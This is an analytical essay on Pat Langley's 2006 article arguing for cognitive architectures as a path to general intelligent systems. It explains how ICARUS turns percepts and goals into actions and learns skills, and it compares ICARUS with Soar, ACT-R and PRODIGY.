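# Pat Langley's "Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems" (2006)

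## What did Langley argue in 2006, and what was he arguing against?

Pat Langley, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, published "Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems" in *AI Magazine* in the summer of 2006. He complained that AI had split into subfields, each working on one ingredient of intelligence such as planning or vision, and that few researchers still tried to build a general intelligent system. By this he meant an artificial system that combines many cognitive abilities and uses them across many domains, as people do. He argued that research on cognitive architectures was an important way to return to that aim.

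Langley worked at Stanford University at the time and had written some of the first programs for scientific discovery. He had also helped to set up one of the subfields he was criticising, machine learning. He became the founding editor of the journal *Machine Learning* in 1986, according to the speaker's biography for his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*.

A cognitive architecture is a theory, in the form of software, of the parts of a mind that stay fixed: its memories, the form in which it holds knowledge, and the processes that use and change that knowledge. In *Cognitive architectures*, a survey they wrote at about the same time as the 2006 article, Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009) explain that one architecture can work with many bodies of knowledge, just as one computer can run many programs. An agent that drives a car and an agent that plays solitaire could share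 an architecture and differ only in the contents of their memories. They also compare an architecture to a building, whose foundation and rooms stay put while the owner moves the furniture. Researchers disagree about which abilities belong in the architecture. Some build in an ability such as planning, while others leave it to knowledge that a programmer or experience supplies later.

### The special issue and its sponsors

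Langley's article is one of seven in AI Magazine's *Vol. 27 No. 2* (2006), a special issue titled "Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research". The editors, Nicholas Cassimatis, Erik Mueller and Patrick Winston, took the title from a symposium that Winston and Cassimatis chaired in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2004 for AAAI, the learned society that publishes the magazine. Five of the articles have close counterparts among the symposium papers listed under *AAAI Fall Symposium 2004* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, but Langley's does not.

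DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, helped to fund Langley's work and had its own interest in the subject. In *Integrated Cognition*, a report for DARPA from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Rolfe and Haugh (2004) pointed to the national security benefits of human-level machine intelligence and conceded that no computer yet had the intelligence of a five-year-old child. They assessed more than fifteen systems, including Langley's own architecture, ICARUS, on six dimensions, among them learning strategies, reasoning mechanisms and kinds of knowledge. They considered progress on any one dimension difficult and progress on several at once "DARPA hard". They credited Langley with prompting a key diagram of the task's scope and difficulty. Langley was therefore writing for a sponsor and an audience that already wanted integration, which may be why he spent little space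 arguing that it was needed.

### From component methods back to whole systems

Langley began by arguing that AI's founders wanted to build artefacts with the intellectual range of people, and that by 2006 their successors had largely given this up. Researchers in computational linguistics, planning and computer vision studied component methods, or algorithms for a single ability, and seldom asked how the abilities would interact. Those in machine learning and knowledge representation worked on idealised tasks such as classification. Langley granted that this division of labour had brought progress within each subfield and many successful applications, but the applications were narrow. Broader ones, such as household robots that take instructions, tutors as good as human teachers and believable characters for interactive entertainment, would require abilities that work together.

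A household robot asked to clear a table, for example, has to understand the request, find the plates, put its actions in order and change the plan if a cup turns out to be full. A vision researcher could spend years on better ways to find plates without learning what a planner needs to know about them. Langley and colleagues make the same point in their survey, where they contrast cognitive architectures with expert systems, which show skill only within a narrow field.

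Langley's history is somewhat too tidy. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, agreed that the field began as an inquiry into the nature of intelligence. But in *Artificial intelligence*, Simon (1995) wrote that it had at least three goals from the beginning. These were to build programs that exhibit intelligence, to build programs that do so by the same processes as people, and to build programs that take over some of the world's work. One of the working programs he mentions balanced assembly lines, which is as narrow an application as any that Langley had in mind. Since specialised programs had a place in AI from its first years, Langley's complaint makes better sense as a criticism of the balance of effort in 2006 than as a claim that the field had abandoned its only purpose.

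### Newell's twenty questions

Langley drew his diagnosis from Allen Newell's commentary on a psychology symposium, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972). Newell had worked with Simon on some of the earliest AI programs and did as much as anyone to establish the idea of a cognitive architecture. He admired every paper at the symposium but could not see how they would ever fit together. He observed that psychologists kept discovering new phenomena and trying to explain each one by deciding between two opposites, such as serial or parallel processing, or nature or nurture. He listed fifty-nine phenomena, which had come to him in a few minutes, and twenty-four oppositions.

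This resembles the game Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions, and each answer narrows the possibilities. Newell complained that psychology's questions never seemed to get answered. Hundreds of papers had dealt with the order in which people most easily report what they hear in both ears at once, and another explanation had just appeared in *Science* as he was preparing his remarks.

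Newell traced the trouble to two causes. The first was that experimenters described some mental operations but left out the control structure, the rules that determine which operation comes next. A person can do the same task by quite different methods, depending on goals, background knowledge and small details of the task, so someone could always propose another method that would fit the data. The second was that psychologists compared their experiments only through loose summaries, so a single new result could seem to upset a large body of work without anyone having to account for the rest of it. As remedies, Newell suggested models complete enough to perform the experimental task, a joint study of everything involved in one complex task such as chess, or a single program that would perform many different tasks. A cognitive architecture is a natural way to attempt the single program, since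 the architecture stays the same from task to task.

Before Langley applied Newell's paper to AI, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2004), in *“Pulling it All Together” via Psychometric AI*, had suggested it as a rallying cry for the symposium in Arlington. Newell, however, had exempted AI from his complaint. Near the end of the paper, he wrote that in AI "we have the ingredients of accumulation," because researchers kept producing programs that did everything their predecessors did and more. Langley argued that AI had since lost this advantage, and that Newell's criticism of psychology had become equally fair to AI.

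However, only Newell's complaint that nobody combines the separate pieces of work applies to AI. His puzzle about hidden methods hardly arises, because an AI researcher writes the program and knows what method it uses. Results within a subfield do accumulate, and Langley acknowledged this progress.

### Integrated systems and unified theories

Langley compared three paradigms for how the parts of an intelligent system interact. In a multi-agent system, separate modules send messages directly to one another. The designer specifies each module's inputs and outputs, but not how it works internally. In a blackboard system, modules interact only through a shared memory of current beliefs and goals. Each module reads and changes this memory, and runs when the memory's contents match a pattern the designer has set for that module. A cognitive architecture also has shared memories, but the designer's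 decisions about one part limit the decisions about all the others.

The difference becomes clear when engineers want to replace a part, such as a household robot's planner. In a multi-agent system, the planner receives a goal and a description of the room and returns a list of actions. The engineers can substitute any faster planner that handles the same messages, without changing the rest of the robot. They can do the same in a blackboard system if the new planner uses the notation of the shared memory. In a cognitive architecture, however, the planner might draw on the same stored procedures that the robot uses to act, and the robot might learn new procedures from the record of subgoals that the planner leaves behind. A faster planner that returned only a list of actions would give the learning process nothing to work on. The engineers would have to find a planner that suits the existing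 memories and learning process, or redesign all three together.

Researchers who build multi-agent systems count easy replacement of modules as an advantage because it lets separate teams develop them. Newell saw a drawback. In 1972 he had complained that psychology's theories were so "loose jointed" that a critic could pull out one part and attack it by itself. Freely replaceable modules are just as loosely connected, so if the planner fails, the designer learns nothing about whether the memory has the right form. In his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell therefore called for a unified theory, one set of assumptions in which each design choice constrains the others, rather than just an integrated system whose parts work together. He argued that a great many models can fit the experimental data on a single ability, but far fewer can if the same assumptions must also account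 for memory, problem solving, language and perception.

Langley followed Newell here, and he set out four matters on which the designer of a cognitive architecture makes a commitment:

- the short-term and long-term memories that hold the agent's beliefs, goals and knowledge;
- the way in which those memories represent and organise their contents;
- the processes that operate on the contents, both to produce behaviour and to learn;
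- a programming language in which to write agents that embody the other commitments.

The programming language is more than a convenience, because it helps test the theory behind an architecture. Newell had compared studying human thought to working out a computer's machine language when one can see only the outputs of its programs. The designer of an architecture works in the opposite direction, specifying a language and then finding out what agents people can write in it. If programmers must keep stepping outside the language to get an agent to work, that is evidence against the theory.

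Robots and tutors give a practical reason to want an integrated system, but all three paradigms can supply one. The preference for mutual constraint comes instead from Newell's scientific aim, and an engineer who only wants a robot that clears tables may sensibly prefer parts that are easy to replace. Unity also has a practical benefit, since modules with a common representation need no translation between them and each can use what the others have learned. The size of this benefit depends on the system, and Langley did not measure it.

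Others who shared Langley's goal and his impatience with isolated components disagreed that an integrated system should also be unified. Rolfe and Haugh assumed that a human-level thinking machine would need many distinct components, possibly hundreds, that differed in structure and in how they represented knowledge, reasoned and learned. Simon expected general theories of cognition to grow out of programs that each simulated a particular kind of task.

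### How strong the claim is

Langley asserted the need for integration but did not demonstrate it. He reported no comparison in which an integrated system outdid a collection of separate programs at tutoring or housework. In the survey, Langley and colleagues likewise write that commercial and government applications increasingly require integrated systems, but they give no figures to support this. They do list practical uses of cognitive architectures in military training simulations, school tutoring and computer games. These are respectable evidence that an architecture can support a working product, but they don't show whether a good team could have built the same products from component methods. The need for integration is plausible for a robot that must see, plan and converse. It is less obvious for a tutor, where it depends largely on how much of a human teacher's work the tutor has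 to take over.

The appeal to human psychology calls for similar caution. Newell and Langley both wanted AI researchers and psychologists to work as allies, and in 2006 people were the only general intelligent systems either group could study. That is a good reason to look to psychology for ideas. Human intelligence shows that general intelligence is possible, but a machine may not need the same kinds of memory, or have to follow the same steps, to achieve it. Simon had treated these as separate questions, citing the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems, as a program that exhibits intelligence, and the General Problem Solver as one that does so by humanlike processes.

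Langley's claims are modest enough to withstand most of these objections. He called research on cognitive architectures "an important path" to general intelligent systems and "a viable approach" to building them, but he didn't guarantee that it would succeed. He acknowledged that Soar and ACT-R were older and more developed than his own architecture, ICARUS, and he ended with topics that researchers in the area had neglected. Anyone who cites the article for the view that general intelligence needs a unified architecture therefore attributes to him a stronger thesis than he defended. The article doesn't discuss safety or human control. Langley supported his claim that the approach is viable mainly with the example of ICARUS, which takes up most of the article.

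## How does ICARUS turn perceptions and goals into actions?

ICARUS controls an agent that acts in a physical environment, real or simulated. Langley's main example is an agent that drives a car around a simulated city and delivers packages. ICARUS runs in short cycles. In each cycle, it receives a description of the objects around the agent, infers what is true of them, chooses an action that serves the agent's goal, and carries it out. When it has no usable procedure for a goal, it treats the goal as a problem to solve and turns the solution into a new procedure.

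### Principles and memories

Five principles set ICARUS apart from most other cognitive architectures:

- Cognition rests on perception and action, so every symbol links to something the agent can sense or do, or can imagine sensing or doing.
- Concepts and skills are different kinds of knowledge. A concept is a definition that recognises a kind of situation, and a skill is a procedure that brings one about.
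- Long-term memory is hierarchical, with complex concepts and skills built from simpler ones.
- Everything in short-term memory is an instance of something in long-term memory. An agent cannot believe that it is in a lane unless it has a concept of being in a lane.
- Recognising situations comes before executing skills, and problem solving depends on both.

More than ten years after the article, Langley's collaborator Dongkyu Choi gave much the same list in *ICARUS’ Implications for the Standard Model of Mind* and argued that other researchers should adopt most of it.

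The architecture has six memories, two for lasting knowledge and four whose contents change from moment to moment.

| Memory | Contents | Example from the driving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term conceptual memory | Concepts | What counts as being in a lane |
| Long-term skill memory | Skills, filed under the goals they achieve | How to turn right at an intersection |
| Perceptual buffer | Objects now in view, with their attributes | A lane line at distance −5 |
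| Belief memory | Instances of concepts that hold now | The car is in a particular lane |
| Goal memory | Current goals and subgoals, with the skills chosen for them | Drive well in this stretch of street |
| Motor buffer | Actions to carry out now | Turn the steering wheel |

### From percepts to beliefs

At the start of a cycle, the simulator fills the perceptual buffer with the objects the agent can see. Each object has a type, a name and some attributes, most of them numbers. ICARUS compares these percepts with its concepts. A primitive concept refers directly to percepts and can include arithmetic tests, while a higher-level concept refers to other concepts. ICARUS therefore works from the bottom up, inferring simple beliefs from percepts and more abstract beliefs from simple ones, until nothing further follows.

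In-lane is a primitive concept that holds between the car and a lane line if the line's distance is greater than −10 and at most 0. Langley's example percepts include three lane lines: g599 at −5, g600 at −15, and g601 at 5. Of these, only g599 is within the range, so ICARUS adds the belief (in-lane me g599), where "me" stands for the agent's own car.

Driving-well-in-segment is a higher-level concept, where a segment is a stretch of street. It requires the car to be in the segment and in a lane, centred in that lane and aligned with it, with the steering wheel straight. In Langley's example the wheel is not straight, so ICARUS cannot infer that the car is driving well, and an agent with this goal still has to act.

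### From goals to actions

A skill has the same name as the concept it achieves, which lets ICARUS look up skills by goal. A higher-level skill lists subgoals in order, and a primitive skill lists actions such as steering. To act, ICARUS starts at the top-level goal, finds a skill for it, moves to one of that skill's subgoals, and repeats this until it reaches a primitive skill whose actions the agent can carry out.

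Langley and Choi (2006), in *Learning Recursive Control Programs from Problem Solving*, specify the conditions on such a path. No goal along the path may already be satisfied. The primitive skill at the bottom must have its requirements met, and every skill on the path must satisfy its start conditions unless the agent was executing that skill on the previous cycle.

When several paths qualify, ICARUS uses two preferences to choose between them. Within a skill, it takes the first subgoal that does not yet hold, so an agent whose car drifts out of its lane goes back to the subgoal of being in the lane. Between paths, it takes the one that shares the most, counting from the top, with the path it followed on the previous cycle, which keeps the agent from dropping a manoeuvre halfway through.

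Langley presents two skills for driving-well-in-segment. Both require a straight steering wheel to start, and both list a straight wheel as their last subgoal. Start conditions matter only when a skill begins, so an agent already executing one of these skills can turn the wheel to change lanes and straighten it at the end. But if the wheel is already turned and neither skill is under way, neither can begin.

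### When no skill applies

The next step is a reconstruction based on the two printed skills and the rules in Langley and Choi's paper. The full delivery agent may have had another skill that covered this case. If not, the agent has reached an impasse, where its knowledge gives it no next step, and ICARUS turns to means-ends problem solving. It works backward from the goal to subgoals until it finds one it can achieve directly.

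ICARUS first looks for a primitive skill that has the goal among its effects. If it finds one that cannot start yet, it makes the skill's start condition the new subgoal. If it finds none, it breaks the goal concept into its parts and makes an unmet part the new subgoal, choosing at random when there are several. It keeps the unfinished goals on a stack, with the current one on top.

Suppose no single action produces good driving and the car meets every part of the definition except the straight wheel. ICARUS then pushes the subgoal (steering-wheel-straight me) onto the stack. If the agent has a primitive skill that straightens the wheel, it executes that skill. Inference then adds the belief that the wheel is straight, followed by the belief that the car is driving well in the segment, and the goal is met. If the car had also been out of alignment, straightening the wheel might have allowed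 one of the printed skills to start, and ordinary execution could then have achieved the goal.

ICARUS executes a skill as soon as it can, without waiting for a complete plan. This suits an agent that has to act, and it saves memory because ICARUS stores only the current stack. But it can also leave the agent in a position it cannot recover from. ICARUS then records the skill that caused the trouble and restarts the problem, although a real car, unlike a simulated one, often cannot go back to the beginning.

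### Learning a skill from the solution

ICARUS learns a new skill whenever it achieves a goal or subgoal by problem solving. It needs only one example, and the form of the skill depends on how it solved the problem.

If ICARUS broke a concept into parts, the parts that initially held become the new skill's start conditions. The parts it had to achieve become the subgoals, in the order it achieved them. If it worked backward from a primitive skill, the new skill has two steps. The first brings about the primitive skill's start condition, and the second executes the primitive skill. The new skill can start whenever its first step can. Li, Stracuzzi and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Hierarchical Skills from Problem Solutions Using Means-Ends Analysis*, state essentially the same rule.

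For the car with the turned wheel, the rule gives a skill of this form:

- **Goal:** the car is driving well in the segment.
- **Start conditions:** the car is in the segment and in a lane, centred in that lane and aligned with it.
- **Subgoal:** the steering wheel is straight.

Variables replace "me", g599 and the segment's name, so the skill applies to any car and any lane. ICARUS would also store the action that straightens the wheel under the goal of a straight wheel, unless it had already done so.

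Langley and Choi give a complete solution to a simpler problem in the Blocks World, a standard test in which a hand moves blocks on a table. Block C sits on B, B sits on A, and the goal is to clear A. Lifting B would clear A, but the hand can lift B only if B is clear and the hand is empty. ICARUS makes that condition a subgoal, breaks it into its two parts, and lifts C to clear B. The hand is now full, so ICARUS puts C on the table and then lifts B. ICARUS learns four skills from this solution. One of them clears a block by first clearing the block above it, so the same skills work on a stack of any height.

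A learned skill will achieve its goal if the agent can execute it to the end, the primitive skills are described accurately, and nothing outside interferes. Langley and Choi do not guarantee that the agent can finish the skill. They suggest that ICARUS would have to look ahead before acting, or learn more start conditions from its successes and failures, to ensure this.

### Experiments in three domains

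Langley and Choi compared ICARUS with and without learning in the Blocks World. They supplied nine general concepts, four primitive skills and a concept for each of four types of goal. They then gave it sixty random problems, ten each with 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 blocks. It had up to five attempts at each problem and at most 50 cycles per attempt. The figures below are averages over 200 runs.

| Blocks | Cycles, learning | Cycles, no learning | Seconds, learning | Seconds, no learning | Solved, learning | Solved, no learning |
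|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.25 | 52.52 | 4.03 | 8.82 | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| 15 | 11.22 | 98.82 | 11.13 | 94.93 | 99.5% | 81.6% |
| 30 | 11.67 | 95.89 | 40.85 | 344.49 | 99.5% | 82.6% |

With learning, the number of cycles fell and then stayed roughly level while the problems grew sixfold, but computing time still rose tenfold. Langley and Choi traced the rise to the time spent matching concepts against more objects, which learning doesn't reduce. The failures without learning depend partly on the search limits they set, since more search would have solved more problems but required more computation.

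The second domain was FreeCell, a solitaire card game played with every card visible. Langley and Choi gave the system 24 concepts and 12 primitive skills. They tested it on twenty problems each with 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 cards (a full game has 52) and averaged the results over 300 sets. Learning helped less evenly than in the first domain. The 20-card problems often needed moves between columns that smaller problems had never required, and the versions with and without learning did about equally well at that size. After experience with those problems, the learning version handled 24 cards with much less effort and solved about 80 percent of the problems, compared with around 50 percent without learning.

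The driving experiment was much smaller. The agent began with 41 concepts and 19 primitive skills for accelerating, slowing down and steering, and had to reach another street by turning right. Langley and Choi repeated the task over several trials and averaged the results across ten sets of trials. With practice, the agent did almost no planning and needed fewer cycles in total. Execution time rose slightly, because on the first trial the car happened to roll in the right direction while the agent was still planning. In a typical run the agent learned five skills, which also worked on streets with more lanes.

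These results are good evidence that the learning method works, especially in the Blocks World. They are little evidence of whether ICARUS beats other systems, because it was compared only with a version of itself without learning or, for driving, with the same agent's earlier trials. Each domain also had its own concepts and primitive skills, and nobody tested whether practice in one domain, such as cards, helped in another, such as driving. The method also sometimes failed, as on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The learned skills worked only about half the time, and in the other runs ICARUS tried to move the smallest disk to the wrong peg.

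### What people wrote by hand

The delivery agent in Langley's article had 15 primitive and 55 higher-level concepts, along with 8 primitive and 33 higher-level skills. Langley and Choi say they defined all concepts manually at the time. In their experiments, they also wrote the primitive skills, and ICARUS learned only how to combine them.

It is less clear where the delivery agent's higher-level skills came from, but at least some were probably learned. Two of the five skills the driving agent learned are nearly identical to the two Langley prints for driving-well-in-segment. Learning would also explain why those skills require a straight wheel at both the start and the end. The wheel was straight when the agent began, so a straight wheel became a start condition. Changing lanes then turned the wheel, and the agent had to straighten it again.

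Practice made the agent much faster at reaching goals that its programmers had already described, using actions they had already defined. If they had left out the concept of a lane, the agent could not have recognized lanes or had the goal of being in one.

### Later limits and extensions

In 2006 ICARUS could execute only one skill at a time, which is awkward for a driver who has to steer and accelerate together. Choi's *Concurrent Execution in a Cognitive Architecture* (2009) offered two solutions. In the first, the programmer marks certain subgoals as parallel and is responsible for any conflicts between them. In the second, ICARUS tracks the resources each action needs. Steering needs the hands and accelerating needs the right foot, so ICARUS can do both at once, but a second action that needs the hands has to wait.

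Choi tried the second method on a right turn in a newer version of the driving simulator. The serial agent headed dangerously towards a building in four of five trials, while the concurrent agent completed the turn properly in four of five. He called the results preliminary, and five trials are too few for a reliable rate. A plausible explanation is that steering slowed the car and the serial agent could not accelerate until it had finished steering.

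Another limit was that a programmer fixed the agent's top-level goals in advance. In *Nomination and Prioritization of Goals in a Cognitive Architecture*, Choi added a long-term memory of general goals, each with a default priority and, in most cases, conditions that make it relevant. For example, when a pedestrian steps in front of the car, the agent adopts the goal of stopping, then drops it once the pedestrian has gone. If three pedestrians step out, the agent has three goals, whereas the older version could attend to only one pedestrian at a time.

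ICARUS multiplies a goal's default priority by the degree to which the goal's conditions hold. In Choi's example, an ambulance has a goal of obeying traffic signals, with priority 2 when there is no emergency, and a goal of cruising, with priority 1. When the emergency reaches level 8 out of 10, the condition "not an emergency" holds only to degree 0.2. The priority of obeying signals drops to 0.4, below that of cruising, and the ambulance drives through a red light. At level 3, the degree is 0.7 and the priority is 1.4, so the ambulance stops at red lights again. Choi tested this only on illustrative scenarios, and people still wrote the goals and their default priorities.

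ICARUS also learned only from its own attempts, although people learn much from worked examples. An earlier program called LIGHT could build ICARUS skills from an expert's solution, but it ran as a separate module. Li and colleagues replaced it with the means-ends problem solver that ICARUS already had. They ran the solver on goals that a tutor had already achieved, so it explained each step instead of searching for one. The solver used a simple memory of past events that they had added to ICARUS for another project. This memory recorded when each belief became true and stopped being true.

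In a test of the method on subtraction, ICARUS started with 16 concepts and six primitive skills. It learned seven skills from the worked solutions to 45 − 32, 35 − 17 and 805 − 237, each time building on what it had learned before. It could then account for 2005 − 237 without learning anything new. LIGHT could not use skills from earlier lessons in later ones. ICARUS's ability to do so is a concrete benefit of the unity Langley wanted, since its planner, memory and learning process all used the same skills.

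According to Choi's review, some later variants of ICARUS could also learn new concepts, but the architecture still relied on another system to turn sensor readings into symbols and its chosen actions into movement. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, credit ICARUS with turning symbolic goals into reusable procedures grounded in the environment. That grounding starts from a list of objects already identified and measured, so the driving agent never had to find a lane line in a camera image.

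## How does ICARUS differ from Soar, ACT-R and PRODIGY, and can they be ranked?

The four architectures differ mainly in what they do when their knowledge gives them no clear next step, and in what they learn from finding one. The available evidence doesn't support an overall ranking, and Langley doesn't attempt one. He contrasts ICARUS with the others one feature at a time, without systematically comparing all four, and says he isn't claiming that ICARUS is better.

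The survey that Langley wrote with Laird and Rogers describes all four systems at more length. They chose these systems because they appeared often in the literature and differed in how far they aimed to explain human behaviour. ACT-R was the most concerned with this, followed by Soar, ICARUS and PRODIGY. The survey came out in 2009, but the journal received it in April 2006, two months before Langley's article appeared. It is therefore a companion to the article rather than a later assessment of it, though it also cites some work from 2007 and 2008. Langley and Laird were partly describing their own work, since Langley had helped to create ICARUS and Laird had helped to create Soar.

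Soar, ACT-R and PRODIGY can also be illustrated with the Blocks World problem that ICARUS solved, which was to clear block A when B sits on A and C sits on B. The hand can put a lifted block on the table or on another clear block. The three runs here are reconstructed from the published mechanisms, using simple rules.

### Soar: operators and impasses

Soar, in development since the early 1980s, uses production rules to store its knowledge of how to act. Each rule pairs conditions with actions and fires when its conditions match short-term memory. The rules propose, compare and apply operators, which can be single actions, such as lifting a block, or larger activities. All matching rules fire at once, but Soar selects only one operator at a time.

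At the start only C is clear, so the rules propose one operator and Soar lifts C. The rules then propose two operators, putting C on the table and putting it back on B. If no rule prefers either, Soar reaches an impasse. It creates a subgoal of choosing between them and works on it like any other task. If it has rules that predict the effects of actions, it can try both options in memory. Putting C back on B only restores the starting position, but putting it on the table frees the hand to lift B, which clears A, so Soar chooses the table.

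Soar then learns from the impasse through chunking. It traces which features of the original situation led to the result and makes them the conditions of a new rule. Here, the rule would prefer the table whenever the hand holds a block that would otherwise get in the way again. The next time, the rule fires and the impasse doesn't arise. Soar also creates subgoals when no rule proposes an operator, or when it has selected an operator but doesn't know how to apply it.

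### ACT-R: buffers, utility and activation

ACT-R belongs to a family of architectures dating back to the late 1970s, and its main purpose is to model human cognition. It has separate modules for vision, movement, goals and remembered facts. Each module has a buffer that holds one small structure, called a chunk, and together the buffers make up short-term memory. (In Soar, a chunk is a learned rule.) Production rules test and change the buffers, but only one rule fires at a time.

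Suppose the goal buffer holds "clear A". Since C is on top of B, a rule replaces this goal with "clear B", and the old goal passes into declarative memory, the long-term store of facts. Another rule lifts C. Two rules now match, one for putting C on the table and one for putting it back on B. ACT-R picks the rule with the higher utility, which the survey defines as follows:

utility = (probability of success × value of the goal) − expected cost

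ACT-R measures a rule's cost in time and adds some random noise to its utility. If the goal is worth 20 seconds, a rule that succeeds 90 percent of the time and takes 5 seconds has a utility of 13 before noise, while one that succeeds 30 percent of the time and takes 4 seconds has a utility of 2. With values like these, ACT-R would usually put C on the table, but the noise could sometimes make it choose the worse rule.

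ACT-R then has to recall its old goal before it can lift B. Each chunk in declarative memory has an activation, which rises with use and decays otherwise. If the activation is too low, ACT-R fails to retrieve the chunk, much as a person interrupted in a task may forget what the task was for.

Practice updates these activations, along with the costs and success rates of the rules. ACT-R also learns new rules by production compilation, which merges two rules that fire one after the other. For example, it could merge the rule that recalls the old goal with the rule that acts on it, producing a single rule that lifts B without the recall. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that a new rule starts with a low utility, so ACT-R must learn it several times before using it.

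### PRODIGY: planning and explanation

PRODIGY grew out of research on planning and was developed mostly between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. Its domain rules describe what each action requires and what it changes. Its control rules guide the search for a plan by selecting, rejecting or preferring goals, actions or states.

Like ICARUS, PRODIGY uses means-ends problem solving and reasons backward from clearing A to lifting C. The hand is then full, so PRODIGY has to put C down before it can lift B. Without control rules, it chooses where at random. If it chooses to put C back on B, the plan makes no progress, so it backtracks and tries the table. The finished plan is to lift C, put C on the table and lift B. ICARUS would have lifted C before working out the remaining steps.

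PRODIGY then applies explanation-based learning. It reviews the record of its search and uses its domain rules to prove why a choice succeeded or failed. From the failed choice, it could derive a control rule against putting a held block on one that needs to stay clear. Checking many learned rules can take longer than the search they save, so PRODIGY keeps statistics on each rule and retains only those that make problem solving more efficient.

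### The four architectures in 2006

Each architecture would clear the next stack more easily, but for a different reason. ICARUS would have a procedure for clearing a block, Soar a rule for making a choice, ACT-R a way to skip a memory retrieval, and PRODIGY better guidance for its planner.

| | ICARUS | Soar | ACT-R | PRODIGY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Hierarchies of concepts and skills | Mainly production rules | Production rules and declarative facts | Domain rules and control rules |
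| Link between long-term and short-term structures | Every short-term element is an instance of a long-term one | Rules match elements of short-term memory | Rules match chunks in buffers, some of them retrieved from declarative memory | Rules match the current state and goals |
| Control | Executes a skill for the goal, or solves the problem if none applies | Selects one operator at a time, with subgoals at impasses | Fires one rule at a time, chosen by utility | Means-ends planning, guided by control rules |
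| Learning | New skills from solved problems | Chunking | Production compilation and updated statistics | Explanation-based learning of control rules |
| Original purpose | Agents in physical environments | General agents with complex abilities | Models of human behaviour | Planning and problem solving |
| Source of entries | Langley's article | Langley and colleagues; purpose from Laird | Langley and colleagues; purpose from Laird | Langley and colleagues |

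ICARUS is strictest about the link between long-term and short-term structures, since its agents can have no belief or goal without a matching concept. By contrast, a Soar rule can add any element to short-term memory, as long as it connects to the agent's current state.

### How Soar and ACT-R have changed

For many years Soar stored all its long-term knowledge as rules. It has since gained a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory for past events. According to Laird, the agent has to save facts deliberately, while Soar records events automatically as snapshots of short-term memory. A Soar agent could look back to find where it last saw block C. Soar also now uses reinforcement learning to adjust numerical ratings on some of the rules that compare operators, and it can forget learned rules it seldom uses.

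ACT-R's outline has changed less. The survey describes separate estimates of a rule's chance of success and the time needed to achieve goals. ACT-R now uses a standard reinforcement-learning method to update each rule's utility from rewards. Researchers have also developed optional modules, including one that estimates short intervals of time and one that learns settings for the agent's control parameters.

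Soar and ACT-R now have much in common, including a similar basic cycle and two similar kinds of procedural learning. Laird suggests that their most fundamental remaining difference may be short-term memory. ACT-R has a fixed set of buffers, while Soar can hold any number of elements. In the block problem, Soar can keep "clear A" in short-term memory while it deals with C, but ACT-R has to store the goal and retrieve it later. The lack of a fixed limit makes complex agents easier to build in Soar, but it also makes Soar less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory.

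Learning involves a similar trade-off. Soar can use a new rule after learning it once, which is an advantage in a working agent. But to model closely how people learn procedures, researchers had to modify Soar so that it learned each rule several times before using it. The same feature can therefore be a strength or a weakness, depending on whether the aim is a capable agent or an accurate model of people.

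### Fighter pilots and robots

Langley cites working systems as evidence that cognitive architectures have practical value. One is TacAir-Soar, a Soar program that flew simulated fighter aircraft in military training. Tambe, Johnson and colleagues (1995) reported in *Intelligent Agents for Interactive Simulation Environments* that TacAir-Soar's pilots had already faced expert human pilots in constrained air-combat simulations. A much larger trial followed in 1997, during a continuous 48-hour training exercise. TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in it, according to Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*. The system could carry out complex plans in real time, coordinate with people and accept new orders in flight.

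This is strong evidence that Soar can support a large integrated system outside the laboratory. It gives no reason to rank Soar above ACT-R, because that would require someone to build comparable pilots in ACT-R and fly them on the same missions.

Langley's other example is a mobile robot that he says is controlled by ACT-R. He cites *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots* (Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues, 2005), but according to its abstract, the architecture is Polyscheme, which combines several specialised methods of reasoning. Cassimatis, one of the editors of the special issue, had helped to develop Polyscheme. The survey by Langley and colleagues also cites this paper for ACT-R.

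Researchers at the same laboratory, the US Naval Research Laboratory, did use ACT-R in a robot that played hide-and-seek, which Schultz (2007) describes in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction*. ACT-R decided where to hide or look, and a separate system handled the robot's movement. Langley's general point therefore holds, but ACT-R was only one part of an integrated system.

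The laboratory also came close to directly comparing two architectures. In its test problem, an astronaut who can see only one wrench asks a robot for "the wrench", but the robot can see two and has to work out which one the astronaut means. The researchers modelled this ability separately in a spatial version of ACT-R and in Polyscheme. They demonstrated a robot that could solve such problems, but Schultz does not report which model worked better or took less effort to build.

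### Do architectures make programming easier?

Langley also claims that a cognitive architecture allows simpler programs and faster development than an ordinary programming language does. This is plausible because the architecture already supplies the memories, the matching process, the control cycle and the learning. The programmers of the delivery agent, for example, did not have to write a new method for searching its concepts and skills. Langley concedes that nobody had compared the code directly.

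A fair test would give the same task to two groups of equally experienced programmers, one using ICARUS and the other using an ordinary language with good software libraries. It would measure how long each group took (including time spent learning ICARUS), how well the programs worked, and how much effort it took to adapt them to another task. Comparing program length would not be enough, because a designer can shorten programs by moving more of the work into the architecture.

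An architecture can also make programming harder. Laird notes that ACT-R's limited short-term memory leads developers of real-world applications to add buffers for particular tasks. An agent that processes language, for instance, may have special buffers for intermediate results. The memory limits are useful for modeling human memory, but application developers have to work around them.

Langley admits that the benefits of closely connected parts are difficult to test and that even qualitative arguments for them are rare. The only example he gives is Langley and Choi's argument about ICARUS.

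### What a fair comparison would measure

The survey proposes several criteria for judging architectures, besides how well they explain human psychology. Most of them are matters of degree that researchers could measure:

- **Generality, versatility and taskability:** how many kinds of environment the architecture can handle, how little work each new one requires, and how many different tasks an agent can carry out on command.
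- **Rationality and optimality:** how often the agent chooses actions that serve its goals, and how close it comes to the best choice its limited resources allow.
- **Efficiency and scalability:** how much time and memory the agent needs, and how these grow as tasks become harder or its knowledge increases.
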